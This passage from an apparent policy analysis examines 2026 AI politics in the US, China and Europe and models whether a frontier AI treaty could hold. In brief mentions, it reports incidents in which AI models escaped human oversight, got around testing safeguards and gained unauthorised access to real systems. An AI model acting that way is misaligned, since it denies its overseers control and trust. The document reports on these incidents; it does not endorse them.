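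The most lopsided result comes from *Trump and AI* (2026), an online poll of 1,007 likely voters on 15 and 16 September. It asked, "Which do you prioritize most when it comes to AI?" Safety got 76 percent and innovation 12 percent, and even among Republicans safety led by 73 to 18. Safety is a very easy answer to choose because the question does not mention China or any drawback of being safe, and "safety" could mean anything from protecting children from chatbots to preventing a catastrophe.

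None of these results measures how many Americans would support an international agreement. People who want AI to slow down may want that whatever China does, or only if China slows down too. On climate change, Tingley and Tomz found that most respondents wanted their country to act regardless of others, but cutting emissions does not usually give a rival a military advantage. A useful poll would ask the same people about slowing down alone, under an agreement that China had also signed, and under one they could not trust to be enforced.

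It is also unclear how firmly people hold these opinions. In the AP-NORC poll, 31 percent approved of how President Trump was handling AI and 67 percent disapproved, so almost everyone gave an opinion. In *Trump and AI*, 19 percent approved, 52 percent disapproved and 29 percent were not sure. The two polls sampled different groups, but the most likely reason for the gap is that many people will give an opinion on AI policy if pressed but not if they can easily decline. Neither party has won the public's confidence on AI. Labow reports that 23 percent trust the Democrats more on the issue, 21 percent trust the Republicans more, and 39 percent trust neither.

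### Safety groups and a divided industry

The campaign for stricter rules now includes many organisations that did not start out worrying about superintelligence. On 16 September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI 2026) and other groups wrote to Senate leaders. The signatories included AI safety groups, such as the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and the Future of Life Institute, as well as Consumer Reports, the conservative Institute for Family Studies, and Common Sense Media, which campaigns on children and technology.

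The letter warns of "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity", citing incidents that summer in which AI models escaped human oversight. It asks for binding government safety standards, mandatory independent audits, and a federal minimum that leaves states free to go further. These are all demands for American law, and the letter does not ask for an agreement with any other country.

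The companies are divided over regulation, whereas business is a single lobby in most models of lobbying. Ortutay and Sanders report that by September the leaders of some frontier AI companies were calling for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up. But people in the industry have paid for campaigns against regulation, mostly through super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. The best known is Leading the Future, whose early backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. By contrast, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First, which supports regulation.

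A single company can also appear on both sides. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that in December, Brockman and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called for standards to ensure that people "remain in control of the future". A company can consistently want some rules and oppose others, but such mixed positions make it hard to say what "the AI industry" wants from a treaty.

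### Money and votes in the 2026 midterms

Terpstra (2026) reported in *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* that AI groups had put tens of millions of dollars into the congressional elections by the end of September. A month later, according to Sledge (2026) in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, they were changing tactics as they faced a backlash from both parties.

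Crypto and AI super PACs got little for their money. In *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, White (2026) counted twelve competitive races where these groups had spent money and a result was known by the day after the election. Their side lost nine of the twelve, and they had spent $74.7 million on the races they lost and $28.3 million on those they won.

However, White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, attributes $170 million of the $250 million to crypto, which leaves about $80 million for AI. Crypto groups spent $58.6 million on three Republicans who lost. White also explains why the industries' own figures look better. Crypto's main super PAC claimed to have backed the winner in 86 of 93 races, but it had picked many candidates who were certain to win, and it backed the winner in 10 of the 18 competitive races.

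There is less evidence on AI alone, but it is similar. The AI groups lost their biggest general election bet, in South Carolina, and most of the Republicans they backed also lost (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Public First called the results a "crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation.

That may claim too much. Democrats won control of Congress, so Republicans backed by AI money could have lost for the same reasons as other Republicans. Voters may not have known who was paying for the advertisements. The results do show members of Congress that they can survive the industry's opposition, which matters if the threat of such spending had kept them quiet.

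*How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that anger about AI data centres helped shape several key races and contributed to Democratic victories.

### The June order and the action against Anthropic

The executive branch changed course on AI in the spring, before most of these polls and campaigns. Bullock (2026) recalls in *Congress Should Do Something* that officials had until then mostly dismissed AI's national security risks and tried to override state safety laws. In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with an unprecedented ability to break into computer systems, and the administration began to take the risks more seriously.

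The White House acted hesitantly. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that it invited AI executives to a signing in late May, then abruptly postponed it. President Trump signed a nearly identical order on 2 June. That order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, opens with a refusal to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation".

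Under the order, companies can give the government up to 30 days to examine their most capable models before sharing them with trusted partners. An earlier version allowed 90 days, according to Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*. Taking part is voluntary, and the order says it does not authorise any mandatory licence.

Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict what foreigners may receive, against two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had to cut off every foreign national, including those on its own staff. It could not sort its users by nationality in real time, so it shut the models down for everybody (Cody 2026, *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold*). The government lifted the controls nearly three weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to more safeguards.

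*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that a senior official blamed the controls on the company's "recklessness" in dealing with the models' vulnerabilities. The Defense Department had been in a separate dispute with Anthropic since February, which the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* cites as a reason to doubt the administration's motives. The Center is a liberal think tank that often criticizes the President, but it accepts that the export controls may have been legitimate.

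The Center reports that OpenAI limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners on 26 June at the government's request, and that the administration approved a broad launch in July. In its view, the voluntary scheme had become a licensing system in practice, with no law authorising it.

In early August the administration reportedly completed the detailed framework the order called for, but did not publish it. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders still did not know, including which models the framework covers and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. An ally that wanted to test an American model before joining an agreement would need an answer to that last question.

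These ten days in June are hard to explain with a unitary-state model. The same administration ruled out licensing and then did something very similar under a different law and through a different department. It could do this without Congress, and a later president could undo it just as easily.

### What the President said

Trump's public statements also changed, though less than his administration's conduct. The Associated Press reported that on 14 September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax". Raw Story's *'People despise Trump' on red hot issue sweeping the nation* (2026) reports that he also argued the United States must beat China in the AI race.

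Three weeks later, on 4 October, he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. In early November, according to Reuters, he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the country far behind China. On 19 November, Bloomberg reported, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but also that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". But by the first week of December, Hashim and colleagues report, his new task force had given AI developers until the end of the month to hire external safety auditors.

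China is the most consistent theme in his statements. In both September and November he judged restraint by whether it would let China get ahead. The unpopularity of his AI policy and his party's losses may have softened his language, but so may the incidents that summer, and the dates alone can't separate these explanations. These statements also do not establish what he would accept if China were bound by the same limits.

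### Congress

Congress had passed no frontier AI law by early December 2026, but the proposals its members were willing to make had changed a great deal since June. That month Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, circulated a draft that would have overridden state AI laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Bullock considered the wider package the best federal framework anyone had yet proposed, but thought overriding the states made it worse than nothing.

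Trahan and Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July with two more members from each party (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). House committees approved eleven AI bills over the summer, but none had reached a vote of the full House by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). In the Senate, the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their own bill (Solender, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, 2026).

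After the election, members of Congress proposed stronger measures. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) announced the outline of what became the SAFE AI Act on 19 November. Hashim and colleagues compare the discussion draft that followed with two other bills. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

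| Bill | Who tests the models | Main demand on companies | Sponsors |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations | Evaluation, but no binding federal safety standards | Democratic |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Approval before releasing an advanced model | Democratic |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government staff inside the companies | Government safety standards, and liability for unintended actions that affect third parties | Two Democrats and one Republican |

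The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three to deal with the speed of development. It would let CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, limit how fast the capabilities of companies' models grow, or the inputs used to develop them. CAISI could also require a certain amount of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect allow it to ban fully automated AI research. The power to issue emergency stop orders would take effect almost at once, but most other measures would take 18 months.

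In polls, Republican and Democratic voters look fairly similar on AI safety, but this similarity does not yet show in how their representatives vote or which bills they sponsor. The original FRONTIER Act had three Republican sponsors and the revised version has none, although Trahan is still talking to Obernolte. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, so they will decide which bills come to a vote, but the President can veto them, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each house.

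Republicans and Democrats have found it easier to agree about China. In early December members of both parties attacked Jensen Huang, the head of chip maker Nvidia, over claims that a company called Megaspeed had diverted Nvidia chips to China. Huang told them he had not known of any diversion. Denying chips to China and slowing AI at home both limit AI development, but a member of Congress can support the first because they want the United States to win.

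### China

China has no competitive elections in which voters who fear AI could change the government, but it is not a single actor either. Its leaders want both safety and rapid growth, its regulators are responsible for different risks, and its companies compete with one another as well as with American ones.

Xi Jinping told the Communist Party's Politburo in April 2025 that AI brought unprecedented risks and opportunities, and called for early warning and emergency response systems. He also urged self-reliance in AI technology. That August, the government published a plan to spread AI through most of the economy by 2030. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment traced the growth of official concern in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (2024). Prominent scientists such as Turing Award winner Andrew Yao had helped bring catastrophic risk into elite policy debates. Sheehan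 did not assume that these discussions would lead to strict rules.

The rules China already enforces are mainly about content. Since 2023, companies offering generative AI to the public have had to pass a security assessment if their services could influence public opinion. Companies have made voluntary promises about more extreme dangers. In December 2024, seventeen of them, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed safety commitments that included testing their models for risks.

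Some of the leading Chinese models are open, so anyone can download and run them. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) gives Kimi K3 and Qwen as examples and notes that the American framework does not cover open models. A government that later wanted to restrict such a model could stop new releases but could not recall copies already downloaded.

Chinese citizens seem much more enthusiastic about AI than Americans do. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83 percent of Chinese respondents thought that AI products and services did more good than harm, compared with 39 percent of Americans. But Ipsos surveys people online, and its Chinese sample is more urban and better educated than the population as a whole.

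Respondents may also hide their opinions. Robinson and Tannenberg, in *Self-censorship of regime support in authoritarian states* (2019), gave some Chinese respondents a list of statements and asked only how many they agreed with, so nobody had to reveal their view of a sensitive one. Measured this way, support for the regime was about 25 percentage points lower than when they asked directly. Questions about AI are less sensitive than questions about the regime, though perhaps not by much when the leadership has made the technology a national goal. The 83 percent is probably too high, but even a 25-point error would leave China well ahead of the United States.

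### The European Union and the United Kingdom

The European Union's AI Act already covers some of the dangers that the American bills address. Since August 2025 it has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, including loss of human control and help with making weapons. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the French AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in applying the Act.

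In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's rules on AI used for purposes such as hiring and credit decisions, but not its duties on the most capable models. The Commission was therefore more willing to postpone rules against harms at home than rules against harms that cross borders. This was also easier politically, since thousands of European firms use AI to make such decisions and very few develop frontier models.

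Britain's Labour Party promised before the 2024 election to regulate the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models. It won, but had not introduced a bill by the end of 2025. In February 2025 the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, to emphasise crime and national security. Pressure for a law comes largely from within Parliament, where over 100 members of the two houses had backed a campaign for binding rules by December 2025.

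### Harms at home and harms that cross borders

These concerns differ in how much restraint in another country would reduce the harm at home. Such restraint would do little about the noise and power demand of a local data centre, but it could do a great deal to prevent harm from a model built abroad that escaped its developers' control.

| Concern | Where the harm comes from | What one government can do alone |
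|---|---|---|
| Data centres | Buildings nearby | Refuse permission or set conditions |
| Children | Chatbots and apps sold in the country | Regulate what companies may offer |
| Jobs | Employers at home, and foreign firms that use AI to undercut them | Support workers and limit some uses, at a cost in competitiveness |
| Fraud | Criminals, often abroad | Make banks and platforms check more carefully |
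| Catastrophic misuse | Anyone who can get a capable enough model | Control domestic models and defend likely targets |
| Loss of control | Any developer of a powerful enough model | Control domestic developers only |

The categories overlap somewhat. Jobs and fraud fall in between, because a country that restrains its own companies is still exposed to foreign competitors and criminals. Stopping a data centre also limits the computing power available for training frontier models, whatever the neighbours' reasons for objecting, unless the company builds it elsewhere.

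About 8 in 10 Americans give high priority both to keeping AI under human control and to protecting workers, but harms at home have had a more visible effect on elections. According to Chow, data centres have influenced particular races, and nobody has produced comparable evidence for loss of control. A local candidate can promise to block a data centre at a particular site. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders that his main worry about AI was losing his own job to self-driving trucks.

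This evidence comes from journalists' accounts of a single election, not from studies of why people voted as they did, and it may soon be out of date. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, predicts in *2028* (Lehane, 2026) that AI will be the main issue of the next presidential election, but says nobody yet knows which part of AI that will be. Hashim and colleagues mention a poll which found that voters want the next president to support an AI slowdown. A presidential candidate, unlike a candidate for a seat in Ohio, could promise to negotiate a slowdown with other countries.

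## Whether domestic politics would change the stability of a frontier AI agreement

In the benchmark model, an ambitious treaty can have at most three members. A treaty that small would come close to failing on climate change, because nearly every country emits greenhouse gases. It may do better on frontier AI, because nearly all the companies that build the most capable systems are American or Chinese.

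### Two or three states may be enough

Suppose only three states can develop frontier AI, with a = 1 and k = 0. Each would contribute 1 unit of restraint on its own. If all three join a treaty on full terms, each contributes 3, which is what they would jointly prefer. With only two developers, each goes from 1 to 2. The other states have nothing to restrain, so they give up nothing by joining, but their membership adds nothing unless they pay or pressure the developers. They would also want much more restraint than the developers would agree to. If 97 other states each value a unit of restraint at 1, the best contribution for the world is 100 from each of the three developers.

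The benchmark leaves out rivalry, which matters more for AI than for emissions. Suppose rivalry makes a state lose 0.5 for every unit by which its restraint exceeds the other developers' average, and gain 0.5 for every unit by which it falls short. The table shows what a state gains by staying in a treaty that includes every developer. A negative number means it would rather leave.

| States developing frontier AI | Gain from staying, without rivalry | Gain from staying, with rivalry |
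|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.13 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | −1.5 | −2.04 |

Rivalry makes an agreement between two states more stable. Without a treaty, each fears falling behind and contributes only 0.5, so both gain more from a deal that keeps them level. If one leaves, the treaty ends and both go back to racing. In a larger treaty, the remaining members would keep restraining themselves, so the one that left would get ahead of them. With three developers, the two effects cancel exactly, and with four, the temptation to leave is stronger than it would be without rivalry.

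Secret cheating is a greater danger than open withdrawal. If a breach is discovered after one period and ends cooperation for good, each of two rivals complies as long as it values the next period at least half as much as this one, the same threshold as in the benchmark. If a breach stays secret for five periods, the threshold rises to 0.87. If a breach has a 50% chance of putting the cheater too far ahead for anyone to punish, the threshold is two-thirds, even if being far ahead is worth no more than continued cooperation. If a breach is certain to put the cheater that far ahead, the rivals won't comply however much they value the next period.

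Inspections would make cheating harder to hide, but they could also reveal who is ahead. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled teams that can neglect safety to finish first. The risk of disaster could rise when there were more teams, when there was more enmity between them, and when they knew more about one another's capabilities. The last result is a reason for inspectors to report whether a state is complying without revealing how good its AI models are, though it is not an argument against inspections, because the teams had no treaty.

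### What public fear could add

If fear of AI rises equally everywhere, the parameter a rises, but a stable agreement still has at most three members. Each member does more, however, and if the members are the main developers, their efforts could cover most of the problem. Public fear may therefore be more useful for an AI agreement than the benchmark's fixed limit suggests.

Fear may also be much stronger in one country than another. Suppose the United States values a unit of restraint at 3 and China values it at 1. Without a treaty, the United States contributes 3 units and China contributes 1. Under a treaty on full terms, each contributes 4, which leaves the United States 8.5 better off and China 3.5 worse off. China would refuse unless the United States paid it at least 3.5. Without payment, they could still agree on smaller increases, such as from 3 to 3.5 for the United States and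 from 1 to just under 2 for China.

Polls suggest that Americans are more worried about AI than Chinese people are, but neither government's policy simply follows public opinion. Compensating China for restraint would also be awkward. Its AI companies most obviously lack advanced chips, but supplying those would help China race if the deal collapsed. American policy is moving away from supplying them. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that in mid-November the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in overseas data centres. Tariff cuts would be a safer form of compensation. The two governments are already discussing cuts on about $30 billion of imports, though nobody has publicly linked these to AI.

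Other countries could pay too. Twenty countries that each value a unit at 1 would gain 120 in total if two developers each raised their contributions from 2 to 5, and the developers would need only 9 between them to be willing. But each of the 20 would prefer the others to pay, so the free-rider problem would reappear among them.

Some voters want restraint whatever the rival does, and they raise the value their government places on it with or without a treaty. Others want restraint only if the rival also holds back, so they make it politically easier only under a treaty, much as happened at the Bonn summit. If an agreement lowered the cost parameter by 1 in both the United States and China, each country would contribute 3 instead of 2. President Trump took this kind of conditional position when he said that guardrails must not leave the United States far behind China. People who oppose slowing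 down unilaterally may therefore be some of the most valuable supporters of a treaty, provided they believe that China would comply.

### Ratifiers, companies and the next government

Democrats will not have two-thirds of the Senate in January 2027, so a formal treaty would need many Republican votes. On full terms, a three-member treaty fails if the ratifier is even slightly more reluctant than the government, but a two-member treaty survives as long as the ratifier's cost parameter exceeds the government's by no more than half the value of a unit.

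Modest terms would make ratification easier and might attract more members. But if only two or three states are developing frontier AI, wider membership would not be worth the weaker terms, because the extra members would have little development to restrain and the developers would restrain theirs less.

Presidents can also avoid the two-thirds rule. Barack Obama joined the Paris Agreement on his own authority, and in 1972 ordinary majorities in both houses of Congress approved an interim agreement limiting Soviet and American missiles. A 1961 law requires either a treaty or an act of Congress for agreements that limit American armaments in a militarily significant way. It is debatable whether that law would cover frontier AI models.

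An agreement that a president makes alone is easy for the next president to abandon. But Senate approval would not make it much harder to abandon, since George W. Bush withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 without asking the Senate. Congress can make leaving harder, as it did in 2023 when it barred presidents from leaving NATO without the consent of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress. The United States would therefore be most likely to join an AI agreement through an executive agreement with modest duties, which would last only as long as presidents wanted it to, unless Congress wrote the duties into domestic law.

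Marchiori and colleagues found that lobbies can enlarge a treaty if governments join before companies start spending on lobbying. That order does not fit the United States, where AI companies and their investors are already spending heavily on it. In the game where lobbies bid over membership itself, if half of those who lose from restraint belong to a hostile lobby, even a two-member treaty fails unless at least an eighth of those who benefit are organised in support. A three-member treaty needs the same share of each group to be organised.

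Divisions within the AI industry make an agreement easier to sustain. According to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026), executives linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX have urged a slowdown, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to go ahead at full speed. If only a quarter of the cost of a treaty falls on companies that lobby against it, two members can hold together without any organised supporters. But in September, before the United States had negotiated limits with any other country, Trump brought executives together to sign an agreement that relied mainly on self-regulation. That commitment will make it harder for the United States to offer binding limits abroad.

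A model in which lobbies buy policy fits China badly, because companies there depend on the Communist Party much more than the Party depends on their money. Chinese firms may still influence policy by persuading officials that restraint would slow growth or increase dependence on American technology.

Political turnover adds members to an agreement only when each country keeps most of the benefit of its own restraint. A duty to test chatbots before selling them to children might meet that condition, but a limit on training dangerous models would not, because a model that escaped its developers' control could do as much damage abroad as at home.

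The desire to bind successors is also one-sided. An American president might sign a treaty to constrain a future president from the other political party, but China's leaders expect to stay in power, so they lack this motive. They must still consider whether the next American president will keep the promise. If Republicans and Democrats divide over AI before the 2028 election, a president could gain votes from a treaty that only one of the two parties would honour, which would give China even less reason to rely on it.

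### The declarations of autumn 2026

Norms and leadership by example were first seriously tested on frontier AI in the autumn of 2026. On 21 September, the leaders of Norway and Finland published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) with leaders and ministers from 18 other countries and the president of the European Commission. They asked companies to accept mandatory testing before release and UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross dangerous thresholds. A day later, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) put the number of countries at 21.

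On 9 November, President Macron hosted the meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, counted six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions. A day after the meeting, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine countries, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom to the original six.

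Five of those nine countries had already signed the September call. Together the two lists name 24 countries, about an eighth of the UN's members, whereas Finnemore and Sikkink put the tipping point for a norm at about a third. Two months is too short a time to judge a norm. The absence of the United States and China matters more than the number of countries listed, because no standard for frontier AI can achieve its purpose without them.

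These declarations are also weak examples of leadership. Others learn something from a leader's action only if the leader sacrifices something by taking it, and most of the 24 countries have few or no frontier developers. They resemble the states in the earlier weapons example that gave up nothing by joining a ban. Disapproval from those states still led others to join, but those states were numerous and the next group had to make only a moderate sacrifice.

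The Paris Call did include companies that would have to act on it. Developers promised mechanisms to shut down models within their control, including during training. They also agreed to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which is much weaker than the mandatory testing in the September call. The declaration sets no deadlines and no common limit on risk, and Stanciuc reports that the French safety group CeSIA thought it was too weak. AI campaigners could write a stricter text without the main developers, as the landmine campaign did without the main users of mines, but that text would leave out the companies whose restraint matters most.

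UN Secretary-General António Guterres has proposed a broader route. At a summit in Barbados on 23 November, he asked member states to develop, within a year, a framework for managing AI risks with independent oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). He suggested starting with agreed safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements (The Express Tribune, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*). The next day he told the Security Council that countries also needed common methods to evaluate and verify risks (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026).

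Participants in Barbados wanted something in return, and proposed shared regional pools of computing power for poorer countries. Non-developers in the benchmark would pay developers to hold back, whereas these non-developers are asking for access to the technology, perhaps as part of a bargain in which they accept common rules before any of them can build frontier models. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 similarly promised access to peaceful nuclear technology to states that agreed not to have nuclear weapons. An AI version would make later entrants less of a threat to a deal between today's developers, but it would not restrain those developers unless they also accepted limits.

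Laws have spread more easily than international commitments. California adopted a transparency law for frontier developers in September 2025, and New York followed in December with a law that its governor had revised to resemble California's. Both states regulate many of the same companies, which save money when the rules match, so this copying is weak evidence that governments care about each other's example. It may still help, because a company that already tests its models for California loses little if other governments require the same tests. In the benchmark model, this lowers a country's cost of restraint whether or not it joins a treaty, so the country restrains itself more but the treaty gains no members.

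### Washington and Beijing

The most important talks have produced the least demanding commitments. When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, he and Trump agreed to set up a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. This followed weeks of growing calls from prominent people for stricter regulation (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). Xi said AI must develop under human control, while Trump had repeatedly dismissed fears of AI (*China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’*, 2026). *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026) reports that the summit brought no major breakthroughs, but that analysts thought its working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

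In November, Bessent said the two sides would also share methods for testing models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent announced that they had agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions that use AI. Two days before that meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had explained who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

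None of this requires either country to slow down. Both gain from a warning about a dangerous model, and neither government is likely to want a machine to start a war by itself. In the benchmark's terms, they have agreed to roughly what each would have done alone. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump was reluctant in September to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

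Channels of this kind have preceded real limits before, although a sceptic would expect these talks to go no further. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on their hotline in June 1963, less than two months before they signed the test ban. But they had already been negotiating about tests for five years, whereas Washington and Beijing have not publicly begun to negotiate limits on AI development. So far the talks fit Knopf's finding that public pressure can bring a government into talks without having much influence over the terms.

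### What an AI incident might change

The strongest argument that domestic politics would make a difference is that a serious incident would alarm voters in many countries at once and make governments outside an agreement look reckless. Smaller incidents have already had some effect. The September call cites AI systems that got around testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems. A worse incident might lead governments to shut an outsider's models out of their markets or refuse to sell it chips. Either measure would give the outsider a much stronger reason to join than criticism would.

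An agreement between two developers might need this pressure to get started, but not to hold together. With four developers and the degree of rivalry assumed above, the penalty for staying outside has to reach 2.04 before all four will join. If the incident also doubles the value every state places on safety, the treaty requires more of its members and the necessary penalty rises to 7.04. Anger at the holdouts would then have to be about three and a half times as strong for a fourth member to join. An incident is therefore much more likely to deepen an agreement between a few states than to bring in new members.

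Whom people blame may matter even more than how frightened they are. If an American company's model caused the harm, American voters might demand limits at home and want China to accept them too, but if a Chinese model caused it, many would conclude that the United States needed to stay ahead. According to AsiaOne, Bessent already argues that American labs' technological lead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. An accident would help an agreement most if it clearly resulted from the technology and could have happened in either country.

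Attention also fades while governments negotiate. Suppose an incident raises a from 1 to 2 for three developers, and half of the remaining increase disappears each year. Each developer would have to contribute 6 under a treaty signed immediately, 4.5 under one signed after a year, and 3.75 under one signed after two years. But signing quickly is risky if the treaty fixes contributions at 6. If a then fell back to 1, each member would get a payoff of 0, compared with 2.5 without a treaty, and the members would leave the treaty or rewrite it. A treaty that starts with inspections and lets members adjust the limits later could use the alarm without depending on it to last.

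China could react differently. Its leaders can restrict what citizens learn about an incident. But they worry about losing control of society, and they could impose limits on Chinese companies faster than Congress could pass a law. An incident that frightened them might give them reason to do so even if the Chinese public never heard of it, but public alarm in the United States would not.

Domestic politics seems able to change whether the leading states negotiate and how much they would do. There is much less reason to expect it to produce a large treaty with demanding terms. The usual prediction that few states will join is probably right, but for AI a small membership would not by itself mean failure. Cheating and a change of government in the United States look like bigger threats to an agreement than free-riding.

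### Where the benchmark fits AI badly

In the benchmark, restraint adds up, so one state's extra effort can make up for another's neglect. But for some AI dangers, such as a single uncontrolled model that could cause a global catastrophe, safety would depend mainly on the least careful developer. Suppose that three states value the lowest level of restraint among them at 3, 3 and 1, and that costs are as before. The third state chooses a restraint level of 1, and the other two do the same because they would gain nothing by doing more. Nobody is free-riding, because any state that did less would lower its own safety too. But fear in the first two countries doesn't raise restraint unless they can persuade or pay the third to do more. If people in the third country became equally afraid, all three states could move to 3 without needing sanctions against free-riders.

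Many AI dangers probably lie between these cases. Careful developers can strengthen defences against a careless one, for example by fixing software weaknesses before someone else's model exploits them. The more these defences help, the closer AI comes to the benchmark.

The benchmark also leaves out states' ability to exclude outsiders from the benefits of AI. No country can limit the benefits of a stable climate to its allies, but the United States can withhold chips and access to its best models, as it did in June with two of Anthropic's models. If treaty members shared these only with one another, joining would be worth more and larger treaties could hold together. The United States now uses its control over chips to stay ahead of China, and it has not offered access in exchange for restraint.

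Finally, the number of developers may grow. If training a dangerous model becomes cheap enough for a dozen countries, or for companies that can move between countries, an agreement between the United States and China will cover less of the danger each year. The limit of three members would then matter for AI much as it does for the climate.
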